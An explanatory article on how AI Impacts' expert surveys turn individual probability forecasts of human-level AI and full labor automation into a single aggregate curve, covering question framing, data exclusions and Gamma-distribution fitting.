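# Aggregating individual probability forecasts of AI arrival

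## What the surveys ask and what an aggregate forecast is

An aggregate forecast of AI arrival is a single probability curve that analysts build from the separate answers of many experts. The best-known curves come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has run with various collaborators since 2016. The respondents are researchers who publish at the leading AI conferences. Newspapers and policy reports usually quote only the year when each round's curve reaches a 50% probability that machines can outdo people at every task. In the 2023 round, that year was 2047. Analysts calculate the year in several steps, so it need not match any respondent's answer. At most of these steps, a different and equally defensible choice would have produced a different year.

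### One respondent's answer

The raw material is small. For each milestone a respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, a three-point answer. (Half of the respondents receive the years and fill in probabilities; the other half receive probabilities and fill in years.)

A hypothetical respondent who is given the years might put the chance that the milestone arrives within 10 years at 15%, within 20 years at 35%, and within 50 years at 75%. These are three points on her cumulative distribution function (CDF), the curve $F(t)$ that gives the probability that the milestone has arrived by time $t$. Here $F(10)=0.15$, $F(20)=0.35$ and $F(50)=0.75$. The curve can never fall, because a milestone that has arrived by 2040 has also arrived by 2050. Its height is easy to misread as the chance of arrival *in* a given year, rather than *by* that year. The chance of arrival between two dates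 is the difference between the curve's heights at those dates. She therefore gives 20% to the period between years 10 and 20, 40% to the next thirty years, and the remaining 25% to arrival after year 50 or never.

One can also start from a probability $p$ and use the curve to find the time $t$ at which $F(t)=p$, called the $p$-quantile. The 50% quantile, or median, is the time by which she thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived.

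Her answers don't include her median, which lies somewhere between 20 and 50 years out. A straight line between those two points would put it at about 31 years, but a curved line would put it somewhere else. A respondent who is given probabilities and asked for years states his median year directly, but not his probability for a particular year such as 2040. Combining the two forecasts requires first filling in the rest of both curves.

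### The two milestones: HLMI and FAOL

ESPAI uses this format for dozens of narrow tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website, and for two milestones that represent human-level AI in general. The wording of those two matters a good deal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), the journal paper on the 2022 and 2023 rounds, contains both definitions.

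High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents must ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as jury service, and "think feasibility, not adoption", so a machine that nobody buys would still count. They must also assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption. Every HLMI date is conditional on that assumption, so respondents who expect a war or a long research ban to delay HLMI must leave that delay out of their forecasts.

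Full automation of labor (FAOL) is defined by occupations instead. An occupation is fully automatable "when unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers", and FAOL is the point at which this holds for all occupations. The remarks about jury members and feasibility apply here too, but the question does not include the assumption of undisrupted science. Respondents also answer more questions before this one. They first estimate when four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson, AI researcher) will be automated, then think of a job they expect to be among the last automated and estimate a date for it, and then estimate when FAOL will occur.

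In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds, the 50% year for FAOL came more than sixty years after the one for HLMI, although the two milestones are nearly the same by definition. If machines can do every task, it is hard to see which occupation would be left. Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what explains the gap. An aggregate forecast is therefore a forecast for one particular question. Anyone who quotes the HLMI year as "when researchers expect human-level AI" is choosing the earlier of two very different answers without saying so.

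Each question also has a smaller sample than the survey as a whole, because each person sees only part of the questionnaire. Of the 2,778 respondents in 2023, 1,714 gave the answers used for the HLMI curve and 774 received the FAOL question.

### From many answers to one curve

The standard procedure has four steps. First, analysts clean the data by excluding answers that don't describe a forecast, such as those whose probabilities fall as the years go by. Second, they fit a curve to each person's three points to estimate the probabilities that person would give for other years. ESPAI's analysts use a Gamma distribution, a family of curves on positive times with two adjustable parameters. Third, they average the individual curves year by year to get one group probability for each date. Fourth, they bootstrap the average. A computer draws many new samples from the actual respondents, allowing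 repeats, and redoes the calculation on each one to estimate how much the averaged curve would change if other researchers from the same population had replied.

Written out, if respondent $i$ has the fitted curve $F_i(t)$ and there are $n$ respondents, the aggregate is

$$\bar F(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i(t)$$

and the published "50% year" is the date at which $\bar F(t)$ reaches 0.5. Any other height would do as well. In 2023 the HLMI curve reached 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047, so the same forecast could have made headlines with either year.

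Because the aggregate forecast averages probabilities, the year its curve reaches 50% can differ from the median respondent's 50% year. Suppose three respondents give probabilities of 80%, 50% and 5% that AI will arrive within 20 years. The middle respondent's 50% year is year 20, which is also the median of the three 50% years, since one of the others reaches 50% earlier and one later. But the average of the three probabilities is 45%, so the aggregate curve reaches 50% after year 20. With other numbers, it could reach 50% before the median respondent's year.

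The two quantities are easy to confuse because the word "median" fits both. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes the 2047 figure as "a median estimate" of a 50% probability. That figure is the median of the averaged distribution, not the typical researcher's answer.

### Where the method came from

Surveys of experts on this subject are older than the method, and Grace and colleagues list some going back to 2009. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed several groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 and reported the medians of the years that respondents gave. This requires no curve fitting, since the median for a 50% chance is just the middle year when the answers are sorted. Taking medians is transparent, and a few extreme answers have little effect on the result. But it gives dates only for the probabilities in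 the question, and it cannot include respondents who were given fixed years and answered in probabilities.

The 2016 survey asked in both ways, so its analysts needed a way to combine the two kinds of answers. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, and her co-authors published the results as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They introduced the method that later rounds kept, which fits a Gamma distribution to each person's answers and then averages the fitted curves. They also printed plain medians for some questions, which allows a rough comparison. The median of the stated years for a 50% chance of FAOL was 100 years ahead, while the averaged curve reached 50% in 2136, 120 years ahead. Not all of the difference comes from the averaging, because only people who were given the probabilities could state a year, whereas the curve includes everybody.

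Other groups used or varied this approach, including Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who collected answers in 2018, and Baobao Zhang and colleagues, who did so in 2019. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) explains that Zhang's team reworded or altered many of the questions, including the definition of HLMI, so the 2019 results are not a data point in the ESPAI series between 2016 and 2022.

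The ESPAI rounds kept almost all of their questions identical, which is their main strength as a series, but the pool of people invited changed. The 2016 and 2022 rounds invited researchers who had recently published at two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The 2023 round added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR). This could have moved the forecast without anyone changing their mind, but Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the new and old venues held similar opinions.

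The most recent round, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, had the longest delay between survey and publication. According to Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, the researchers answered in December 2024, the results came out in September 2026, and the 50% year for HLMI was 2042.

| Round | When respondents answered | Respondents | 50% year for HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|
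| 2016 | 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | June to August 2022 | 738 | 2060 |
| 2023 | October 2023 | 2,778 (1,714 for HLMI) | 2047 |
| 2024 | December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 |

Some accounts, including Portfolio's, give 2059 for the 2022 round. Both numbers come from the same respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the 2023 results, attributes the difference to small changes in the code and better data cleaning. The difference is only a year, but it is as large as the entire change between the 2016 and 2022 rounds.

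The column of dates doesn't show how many years ahead respondents were looking, a number that falls each year even if the date stays the same. Respondents in 2016 were looking 45 years ahead and those in 2022 about 38, although the date had hardly moved. The date then moved thirteen years earlier between two surveys little more than a year apart, and by December 2024 it was 18 years away.

The 2042 figure reflects what researchers thought at the end of 2024 and was already nearly two years old when it appeared. Citing it as the current view assumes that opinion did not change over the following 21 months. The jump between 2022 and 2023, over a shorter interval, is a good reason to doubt this.

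### Uncertainty, disagreement and sampling error

A published forecast is typically a curve with a shaded band around it, sometimes with many thin lines behind. The curve, the band and the thin lines each show a different kind of spread, and readers often confuse them.

A respondent's uncertainty shows in the slope of her curve. She is more confident about the date if her curve climbs from 10% to 90% over five years than if the climb takes a century. Disagreement is the distance between different respondents' curves, so two people can each be nearly certain of the date and still be fifty years apart.

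The averaged curve combines each person's uncertainty with the disagreement between people, and a reader can't separate the two by looking at the curve. If everyone in a group gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2050, the average at 2050 is 50%. The average is also 50% if half the group is sure that HLMI will come before 2050 and the other half is sure that it won't.

This affects how to read one of the most common figures in the literature. For each milestone, the preprint by Grace and colleagues shows a bar that runs from the year the aggregate curve reaches 25% to the year it reaches 75%. The caption correctly states that the bars represent an aggregate of the participants' own uncertainty, not estimation error. But the bars come from averaged curves, so they also include disagreement between participants, and a long bar does not show that the typical respondent was unsure.

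The thin lines in the 2023 HLMI chart show how much individual respondents disagreed. They are the curves of a random subset of respondents, and they cover a wide range. In a blog summary of that round, AI Impacts noted that individuals "disagreed a lot". But when the survey team asked 671 respondents how much they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, only 10% answered "a lot", while 46% answered "a moderate amount" and 44% "not much". These options weren't defined in years, so the answers don't prove that respondents misjudged their colleagues, but they do suggest that some of them would find the chart surprising.

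The shaded band shows sampling error. The people who answered are a fraction of those who might have, and a different fraction would have given a slightly different average. Sampling error shrinks as the sample grows, and quadrupling the number of respondents roughly halves it. With a million respondents the band would be almost invisible, but the researchers could be just as unsure and just as divided as before. The band around the HLMI curve was thinner in 2023 than in 2022, which Grace and colleagues attribute in the caption to the larger sample, not to predictions converging. A thin band therefore doesn't show that AI researchers broadly agree on the date, still less that the date is known to within a few years.

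Sampling error does matter when comparing one round with another. Thirteen years is a large shift, but individual answers vary so widely that it might reflect who happened to reply. Grace and colleagues checked this on the respondents who had given years for fixed probabilities, using Yuen's test, which compares two averages after removing the extreme answers. For the HLMI shift between 2022 and 2023, they obtained a p-value of .0001, meaning that if the two populations had held the same views, a difference that large would occur by chance in about one in ten thousand pairs of surveys.

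## Preparing the answers

The respondents in that test had all received probabilities and filled in years, but only about half the sample had done so. ESPAI asks every question about the timing of a milestone in two ways. Before analysts can draw a single curve, they have to decide how to combine the two kinds of answers and which answers to throw out. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski (2024) names two key steps that require judgement: fitting a curve to each response and aggregating the curves. Preparing the answers, which comes before both steps, also requires judgement.

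### Two ways to ask for the same curve

In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents estimate how many years it will take until the milestone has a small (10%), even (50%) and high (90%) chance of being feasible. In the fixed-years framing, they estimate how likely the milestone is to be feasible within each of three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years.

For HLMI the longest period is 40 years instead of 50. Grace and colleagues explain that this was a mistake in an earlier survey, which they kept for consistency between rounds. This is another difference between the HLMI and FAOL questions, besides those they list as possible reasons for the gap between the two forecasts.

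The survey assigned respondents to the framings at random in a 1:1 ratio, and to avoid confusion it kept each person in the same framing throughout. In 2023, 875 people answered the HLMI question with years and 837 answered it with probabilities. (That makes 1,712, two fewer than the number given for the headline result.)

Both kinds of answers are points on the same curve. For each point, the survey supplies either the time or the probability, and the respondent supplies the other. The hypothetical respondent gave 15% for 10 years, 35% for 20 and 75% for 50. If she had been asked for years instead, she might have said 7 years for 10%, 30 years for 50% and 80 years for 90%. Those would be three more points on the curve $F(t)$ that she already had in mind. She reports $F(10)$, $F(20)$ and $F(50)$ under the first framing, and $F^{-1}(0.1)$, $F^{-1}(0.5)$ and $F^{-1}(0.9)$ under the second,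 where $F^{-1}(p)$ is the $p$-quantile of her curve.

The two sets of points cover different parts of the curve, though. Three fixed probabilities span most of a person's forecast, however many years it covers, while three fixed periods span the same few decades for everyone. A sceptic who answers 1%, 3% and 10% hasn't said when she would reach 50%, so the analysts have to estimate that year by extending a fitted curve far beyond her last answer. This matters most for FAOL, whose aggregate 50% year in the 2023 round was 93 years away, because nobody in the fixed-years half answered a question about anything beyond year 50.

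### A gap of a factor of two

The two halves of the sample give different forecasts. In 2023, the HLMI curve reached 50% after 17 years (2040) in the fixed-probabilities half and after 34 years (2057) in the fixed-years half. If every researcher had a settled curve in mind and reported it faithfully, the two forecasts would be nearly the same.

Because the assignment was random, the second group is very unlikely to have contained more sceptics. The fixed-years framing also produced later forecasts in 2016 and 2022, so the gap isn't limited to one sample. It must come from the questions or from how analysts process the answers.

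In the preprint, Grace and colleagues write that they don't know whether one framing is more accurate than the other, and that they therefore used both with equal weight. Since the two halves are almost the same size, averaging everyone's curve has this effect automatically:

$$\bar F(t)\approx\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bar F_{\text{prob}}(t)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bar F_{\text{years}}(t)$$

Here $\bar F_{\text{prob}}$ is the average curve of the people who received probabilities and $\bar F_{\text{years}}$ is the average curve of those who received years. The first curve reaches 50% at year 17, when the second is still below 50%. The second reaches 50% at year 34, when the first is already above it. The combined curve therefore crosses 50% between those years. It does so at year 24, which is 2047, when the first curve is about as far above 50% as the second is below it.

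The 2047 figure comes from mixing two questionnaires in equal parts. The first questionnaire alone would have given 2040 as the year by which HLMI has an even chance of arriving, and the second would have given 2057. That 17-year gap is wider than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 rounds.

Equal weights are a reasonable choice for someone who has no grounds for preferring either framing. But if only one framing distorts the answers, the average keeps about half of the distortion. The confidence band reflects only sampling error, so it can be just a few years wide even when the two halves are 17 years apart.

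Comparisons between rounds are more reliable, because every round used both framings. Even the longer of the two 2023 results, 34 years, is shorter than the 37 years Grace and colleagues give for the combined 2022 forecast. The shift also appears within a single framing, where it is close in size to the shift in the combined curve. Among people who stated years, the average time to a 50% chance of HLMI, after removing extreme answers, fell by about 12.5 years between the two rounds, with a confidence interval from 7.6 to 17.4 years.

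Comparisons with other surveys need more care. Müller and Bostrom, for example, asked respondents for years at fixed probabilities, so their results are best compared with the half of ESPAI's answers collected that way, not with ESPAI's published aggregate.

Grace and colleagues count framing effects such as this gap as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts. They argue that if a seemingly unimportant change in wording moves the answers this much, even the aggregate answer to a particular question isn't an accurate guide to when HLMI will arrive.

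### Why the framing might matter

Grace and colleagues discuss possible reasons for the gap between HLMI and FAOL, but they don't propose any for the gap between the framings, so what follows is conjecture.

One possible cause is anchoring, the tendency to lean on whatever numbers a question contains. A respondent who sees 10, 20 and 40 years may take them as a hint about the sensible range, with 10 years as the early extreme. If this is the cause, a questionnaire that asked about 5, 10 and 20 years should produce earlier forecasts. Numbers in a question can have large effects. Grace and colleagues cite an extreme case from Ezra Karger and colleagues, who used two versions of a question to ask college graduates about the existential risk from AI. The estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower for the version that gave the odds of some rare events as examples. AI researchers may be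 less susceptible to such effects because of their quantitative training.

The fixed-probabilities question also suggests that the chance will eventually reach 90%, because it asks how many years that will take. A respondent who doubts this has to reject the premise by writing "never" or an enormous number, whereas in the fixed-years framing she can just enter low probabilities. If this is the main cause of the difference between the framings, the two curves should differ most at high probabilities.

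A third possibility is that some people misread the fixed-years question. It asks for the chance of arrival *within* 10, 20 and 40 years, and each period includes the previous one. A hurried respondent could instead split 100% between the first ten years, the next ten and the twenty after that. Suppose she enters 20%, 30% and 50%. She means that HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving by year 20 and is certain to arrive by year 40, but the intended reading of her answers puts the 50% point at year 40. This mistake can only make a forecast look later than the respondent meant, because the chance for one part of a period can't exceed the chance for the whole. The fixed-probabilities framing has no direct counterpart to it.

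Part of the gap could also come from the curve fitting done after the survey. The figures of 17 and 34 years come from fitted curves, which rely more on extrapolation for people whose probabilities never reached 50% within the years they were given.

### Which answers the analysts exclude

AI Impacts was slow to describe its methods in detail. In its *FAQ* on the survey's methodology, Grace concedes that the blog post on the 2022 round was "terse". The journal paper lists the exclusions for both 2022 and 2023. The counts below treat one person's response about one milestone as one answer. They cover all timing questions together (HLMI, FAOL, occupations and tasks), so they don't show how many HLMI answers the analysts dropped.

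| Reason for exclusion | 2023 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities fall over time | 555 answers (206 people) | 92 answers (38 people) |
| Probabilities sum to 100, from someone who also gave falling ones | 117 answers (67 people) | 27 answers (16 people) |
| No numeric probability | 21 answers | 6 answers |
| No numeric year | 95 answers | 15 answers |
| Incomplete | 568 answers (185 people) | 79 answers (36 people) |
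| Total before exclusions | 17,793 answers (2,752 people) | 5,218 answers (711 people) |

The analysts excluded at most 1,356 answers (7.6%) in 2023 and at most 219 (4.2%) in 2022. These totals are sums of the rows, so an answer that appears in two rows is counted twice.

The first rule removes answers that imply a falling curve. This error can occur in either framing, since a respondent asked for years may give an earlier year for 50% than for 10%.

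The second rule covers people who seem to have split 100% between the three periods. An answer of 20%, 30% and 50% could be a valid forecast, so the analysts exclude it only if the same person gave falling probabilities for another milestone, which suggests that she misunderstood the format throughout.

These numbers differ from those in the preprint, which reports 196 people with falling probabilities and 7 whose answers summed to 100. The journal paper's appendix repeats the preprint's figures in one passage and gives 206 and 67 in another. The table uses the figures from the second passage because it is more detailed.

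The analysts corrected some answers instead of excluding them. They removed percent signs and changed entries like "<20" to 20. A more important correction was for people who entered a date instead of a number of years. In 2023, someone who expected a milestone in ten years might have typed 2033. Read as a number of years, this would turn an early forecast into one of the latest in the sample. The analysts therefore treated any number between 2000 and 3000 as a calendar year and subtracted the year of the survey. This would change an intended answer of 2,500 years to 477, but the error hardly matters because people use the curve for the next few decades.

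### What to do with "never"

Some respondents who were asked for a year wrote "never" or "infinity". These answers are clearly forecasts, and excluding them would remove the most sceptical people in the sample and pull the aggregate earlier, so the analysts kept them. Fitting a curve requires numbers, so they had to choose one to stand for "never".

In 2023, they replaced "never" with 100,000,000 years. For 2022, the journal paper's list of exclusions describes a different rule, which replaced "never" with the largest number any other respondent had given. Under that rule, one person's very large answer sets the value used for every "never", and that value can change from one survey to the next.

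The choice of number matters little because the method averages probabilities. If a respondent answers "never" for all three probabilities, his chance of HLMI by 2047 is practically zero whether the analysts write 100,000,000 years or 5,000, so he lowers the average by the same amount. If the method averaged the stated years instead, a single entry of 100,000,000 among 875 respondents would raise the average by more than 114,000 years.

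Mixed answers are harder to handle. A respondent might say that HLMI has a 10% chance of arriving within 30 years but that the chance will never reach 50%. The placeholder for "never" is then fitted together with a real answer, and its size could affect the shape of the curve in the decades that matter. Grace and colleagues report in the preprint that their analysis was insensitive to the value they chose, but they don't say which other values they tried.

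### Could the exclusions bias the forecast?

Excluding answers is harmless if the people who gave them hold the same views as everyone else. There are reasons to doubt this. Some suggest that the excluded people expect AI earlier than the other respondents do, and some suggest that they expect it later.

The rule against falling probabilities probably makes the forecast somewhat later. For example, two people might both misread the fixed-years question and split 100% between the three periods. One expects HLMI soon and enters 60%, 30% and 10%, while the other expects it late and enters 10%, 30% and 60%. The analysts exclude the first answer because its probabilities fall over time. They keep the second, unless its author gave falling probabilities elsewhere, and it counts as an even later forecast than she intended. Among people who make this mistake, the rule therefore removes those who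 expect HLMI soon and keeps many of the others. The rule about sums of 100 only partly corrects this.

Dropping incomplete answers could have the opposite effect. Someone who gives years for 10% and 50% but leaves the 90% box empty may doubt that the chance will ever get that high. If she had typed "never", the analysts would have kept her answer. Because she left a blank, they discard even her two valid points, which would in principle be enough to determine a two-parameter curve.

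The number of exclusions limits how much damage they can do. Suppose HLMI lost answers at the average rate for 2023, 7.6%. At the date when the published curve stands at 50%, the curve with the excluded people added back would be at

$$0.924\times 0.5+0.076\times g$$

where $g$ is the average probability those people would have given for that date. Even if all of them were certain that HLMI would have arrived, the result would be 53.8%. If all of them were certain that it would not have, it would be 46.2%. Between 2027 and 2047, the published curve rises by about two percentage points a year, so a change of 3.8 points is worth roughly two years, or somewhat more if the curve is flatter around 2047. The true effect is likely to be much smaller, since the excluded people surely didn't all agree with each other. This limit doesn't cover people who misread the question and whose answers stayed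 in, and the published counts can't show how many of those there are.

The change in the 2022 result from 2059 to 2060 gives a rough idea of how much such decisions matter, although Grace and colleagues don't separate the effect of the cleaning from that of the code changes. Their papers may still use the older result, because they put the combined 2022 forecast at 37 years, or 2059, but rounding could also explain this. The journal paper is also inconsistent about the 2016 forecast for FAOL, giving 2136 in the text and 2138 in a table.

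## Fitting a Gamma distribution to three points

After cleaning the data, ESPAI's analysts replace each respondent's three points with the Gamma curve that fits them most closely. Respondents typed their numbers into text fields and, as Adamczewski points out, never saw the curves, so they couldn't correct one that misrepresented their views.

Someone studying one question in one framing could skip the fit and use the raw answers. But comparing even two rounds this way would be awkward, because their fixed-years answers refer to different dates. "Within 10 years" meant by 2026 in the first survey and by 2033 in the 2023 survey.

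### The Gamma family

A Gamma distribution describes an uncertain positive quantity, here the number of years until the milestone. Its density, the probability per year at time $t$, is

$$f(t;k,\theta)=\frac{t^{k-1}e^{-t/\theta}}{\Gamma(k)\,\theta^{k}},\qquad t>0$$

and its CDF is the area under the density up to time $t$:

$$F(t;k,\theta)=\frac{1}{\Gamma(k)}\int_0^{t/\theta}u^{k-1}e^{-u}\,du$$

The constant $\Gamma(k)$ makes the total probability 1. In general a computer has to evaluate the integral, but for whole numbers $k$ it has a simple form. For $k=2$,

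$$F(t)=1-e^{-t/\theta}\left(1+\frac{t}{\theta}\right)$$

The scale $\theta$, measured in years, stretches the curve. Doubling it doubles the number of years until the curve reaches 10%, 50%, 90% or any other probability. The shape $k$ controls how concentrated the forecast is. The mean is $k\theta$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k}\,\theta$, so the standard deviation is 100% of the mean at $k=1$ and 32% of it at $k=10$. When $k$ is above 1, the density starts at zero, rises to a peak at $(k-1)\theta$ years and then falls away in a long tail. When $k$ is 1 or less, the density is highest at the start.

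The Gamma family is a natural choice for waiting times. Unlike a normal distribution, it gives no probability to the past. It is also skewed to the right, which suits forecasts where the milestone could come a few decades early but might come centuries late. When $k$ is a whole number, the distribution has a simple interpretation. For example, a milestone might require two breakthroughs, one after the other, each taking $\theta$ years on average and having the same chance of happening each year until it does. The total wait then follows a Gamma distribution with $k=2$.

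Engineers also fit Gamma distributions to expert judgements. SINTEF, a Norwegian research organisation, has a method called *2-punktsestimat* that fits a Gamma curve to two judgements about remaining lifetime. In its example, the expert gives a mean of 25 years and a 10% quantile of 12 years, and only one Gamma curve matches both (about $k=4.9$ and $\theta=5.1$). ESPAI's respondents make three statements, which a curve with two parameters usually can't match exactly.

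None of this shows that AI researchers' beliefs follow a Gamma distribution. Adamczewski notes that the earlier analyses never justified the choice, and he knows of no strong argument for any particular family of distributions.

### The least-squares fit

With three points and two parameters, the curve will usually miss at least one point, so the analysts need a rule for which misses are worst. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* used least squares. If the respondent's points are $(t_1,p_1)$, $(t_2,p_2)$ and $(t_3,p_3)$, the fit chooses the $k$ and $\theta$ that minimise

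$$S(k,\theta)=\sum_{j=1}^{3}\bigl(F(t_j;k,\theta)-p_j\bigr)^2$$

Each term is a squared vertical gap between the curve and a stated point. The same formula works in both framings.

No formula gives the best $k$ and $\theta$ directly, so a computer searches for them. It starts from a guess, calculates $S$, tries nearby values, keeps those that reduce $S$, and stops when it finds no further improvement. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues fitted the answers to their 2019 survey this way in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), using `optim`, a general-purpose minimiser in the programming language R. By default `optim` uses the Nelder–Mead method, which for two parameters keeps three candidate pairs of values and repeatedly tries to replace the worst pair.

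Both $k$ and $\theta$ must be positive, but an unconstrained search can reach negative values, where the Gamma distribution is undefined. The usual fix is to search over $\ln k$ and $\ln\theta$, which can be any real number, and exponentiate the results.

The starting values should depend on the respondent's answers. If the 50% year is $m$, a reasonable start is $k=2$ and $\theta=m/1.68$, because a Gamma curve with $k=2$ reaches 50% at $1.68\,\theta$. Using the same start for everyone can produce a very bad fit. Suppose the search always begins at $k=2$ and $\theta=20$, a curve with a median of 34 years, and a respondent has answered "never" three times, which the data record as 100,000,000 years. At that date the starting curve equals 100% to the computer's precision, and small changes in the parameters don't alter this, so $S$ stays at 1.07 and the search stops where it began. The average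 then treats a person who thinks HLMI will never arrive as giving it an even chance of arriving within 34 years. The software would report a successful search because it didn't reach an iteration limit. An analyst would notice the error only by checking the size of $S$ or trying several starts.

Such details are found in the code, which was hard to check for the early rounds. According to Adamczewski, it was a collection of notebooks whose cells someone had to run by hand in a particular, undocumented order. He wrote a replacement, *espai*, which is public on GitHub under the username tadamcz. It lets users measure error as squared error in probabilities (the formula above), squared error in years, or log loss. AI Impacts planned to use it for later rounds.

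### Three example respondents

Respondent A gives 3, 10 and 23 years for probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%. Try $k=2$ and $\theta=6$. At year 3, $t/\theta=0.5$ and

$$F(3)=1-e^{-0.5}\times 1.5=0.090$$

The same calculation gives 49.6% at year 10 and 89.5% at year 23. The curve falls below the three points by 1.0, 0.4 and 0.5 percentage points, and $S$ is about 0.00013.

A search would find a slightly better fit at about $k=1.94$ and $\theta=6.1$, where the curve gives 9.6%, 50.4% and 89.6% and $S$ falls to about 0.00005. This changes A's median by only about two months, so the round numbers are good enough.

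Two more respondents have the same shape but longer horizons. All three will be useful when it comes to averaging.

| Respondent | k | θ | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 | 3 | 10 | 23 |
| B | 2 | 18 | 10 | 30 | 70 |
| C | 2 | 60 | 32 | 101 | 233 |

B's curve is A's stretched by a factor of three, and C's is A's stretched by a factor of ten. C is just as uncertain as A in relative terms, although her forecast covers centuries.

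### Answers that a Gamma curve can't match

A, B and C are easy to fit because their answers have the right proportions. Changing $\theta$ multiplies all three years by the same factor, so the ratios between them depend only on $k$:

| k | 50% year ÷ 10% year | 90% year ÷ 50% year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 28.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 1.7 |

The first ratio is larger than the second in every row, as it is for every Gamma curve. No Gamma curve can exactly fit a forecast of 10, 30 and 90 years, because both ratios are 3.

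Typical answers come close to these proportions. Adamczewski gives the median answers to the 2023 HLMI question as 5, 20 and 50 years, with ratios of 4 and 2.5. A Gamma curve with $k=1.5$ has ratios of 4.0 and 2.6. (These are medians of three separate questions, not one person's answers.)

Another respondent might give 10, 20 and 100 years for 10%, 50% and 90% because she thinks HLMI will probably come soon but could take a very long time if the current approach fails. Her ratios are 2 and 5. A Gamma curve needs a $k$ of about 4.5 to rise from 10% to 50% while the years double, and a $k$ that large gives it a thin tail. The least-squares fit, with $k\approx4.5$ and $\theta\approx4.8$, goes through her first two points but reaches 90% at year 35 instead of year 100. It puts the chance that HLMI still hasn't arrived by year 100 at less than one in 100,000, whereas she put it at one in ten.

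This error adds only 0.01 to $S$, the square of the 0.1 gap between the curve's 100% and the point's 90%. Bending the curve towards the third point would add more than 0.01 to $S$ at the other two points.

Adamczewski found the same pattern in the real data. When no Gamma curve fits someone's answers closely, least squares tends to fit two points well and the third badly. In one of his examples, the respondent put the probability at 90% by year 150, but the fitted curve gives 99.98%, which multiplies the odds by 777. The badly fitted point in his examples is always the 10% or the 90% point, because missing one of these can add very little to $S$. A curve that overshoots the 90% point can miss it by at most 0.1, since it can't go above 100%, and a curve that falls below the 10% point can also miss it by at most 0.1. Either miss adds at most 0.01 to $S$. A curve that matches the two outer points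 can miss the middle one by as much as 0.4, which adds 0.16.

At the lower end, the error understates the probability of early arrival. A respondent who says 2, 50 and 80 years sees a small chance of a sudden breakthrough and otherwise a long wait. Least squares fits a curve through the last two points that gives less than a one-in-a-million chance of HLMI within two years, although the respondent said 10%. Such misfits affect the early part of the aggregate curve, including the date it reaches 10%, more than the date it reaches 50%.

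Adamczewski informally estimates that least squares fits more than 15% of the data extremely poorly. But when he refitted the answers with a measure of error that avoids the problem, the aggregate curve hardly changed. He doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small, though he notes that most of the original fits were acceptable. Averaging must also help. If 15% of the curves were 20 points too high at some date, the average would be only 3 points too high, and some of the actual errors are in the opposite direction. The poor fits are therefore a better reason to distrust individual curves, such as the thin lines in the published charts, than to distrust the average.

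### Errors in years and log loss

Least squares could also measure the horizontal gap, between the year a respondent gave and the year at which the curve reaches the same probability. The objective is then

$$\sum_{j=1}^{3}\bigl(F^{-1}(p_j;k,\theta)-t_j\bigr)^2$$

This reverses the priorities. For the answers 10, 20 and 100, a 10% miss is one year at the first point and ten years at the third, so the squared error is a hundred times as large at the third. The curve therefore fits the last point much more closely than the first.

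Log loss, which Adamczewski considers the right measure for this kind of data, stays with probabilities but penalises errors near 0% and 100% more heavily:

$$-\sum_{j=1}^{3}\bigl[p_j\ln F(t_j)+(1-p_j)\ln\bigl(1-F(t_j)\bigr)\bigr]$$

His reason is that moving from 90% to 99.98% is a far greater change of belief than moving from 50% to 60%, although the squared error is about the same. Log loss grows without limit as the curve approaches 100% at a point where the respondent said 90%, so minimizing it keeps the curve from getting too close to 100% there.

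For the respondent who said 10, 20 and 100 years, the three measures give very different curves:

| | k | θ | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her answers | | | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| Squared error in probabilities | 4.5 | 4.8 | 10 | 20 | 35 |
| Squared error in years | 0.7 | 57 | 2 | 23 | 99 |
| Log loss | 1.1 | 37 | 5 | 29 | 91 |

The fit in years puts the chance of HLMI within 10 years at about 30%, three times her own estimate. Log loss spreads the error over all three points, which avoids absurd odds at the far end but moves her median from 20 years to 29. An analyst who cares mainly about the 50% year might reasonably prefer the original method, which reproduces her median exactly. None of the three fits represents her forecast well, because the Gamma family doesn't suit it.

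Errors in years have a further drawback in the fixed-years framing, where many people answer 0% or 100%. A Gamma curve starts at 0% in year 0 and never quite reaches 100%, so an answer of 100% makes the error in years infinite, whereas errors in probabilities are always finite.

### Why the code for "never" hardly matters

The tolerance that makes the fit poor for long tails also explains why Grace and colleagues found that their results barely depended on the number used for "never".

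Suppose a respondent, like B, gives HLMI a 10% chance within 10 years and a 50% chance within 30, but says that its probability will never reach 90%. A Gamma curve with $k\approx2.15$ and $\theta\approx16.4$ passes through the first two points and is practically at 100% by year 500. Whether "never" is replaced by 500, 5,000 or 100,000,000 years, the gap at the third point is therefore 0.1 and the penalty is 0.01, so the search ends at the same curve. That curve reaches 90% at about year 67, so the method treats this respondent almost exactly like B, who expects the probability to reach 90% in 70 years.

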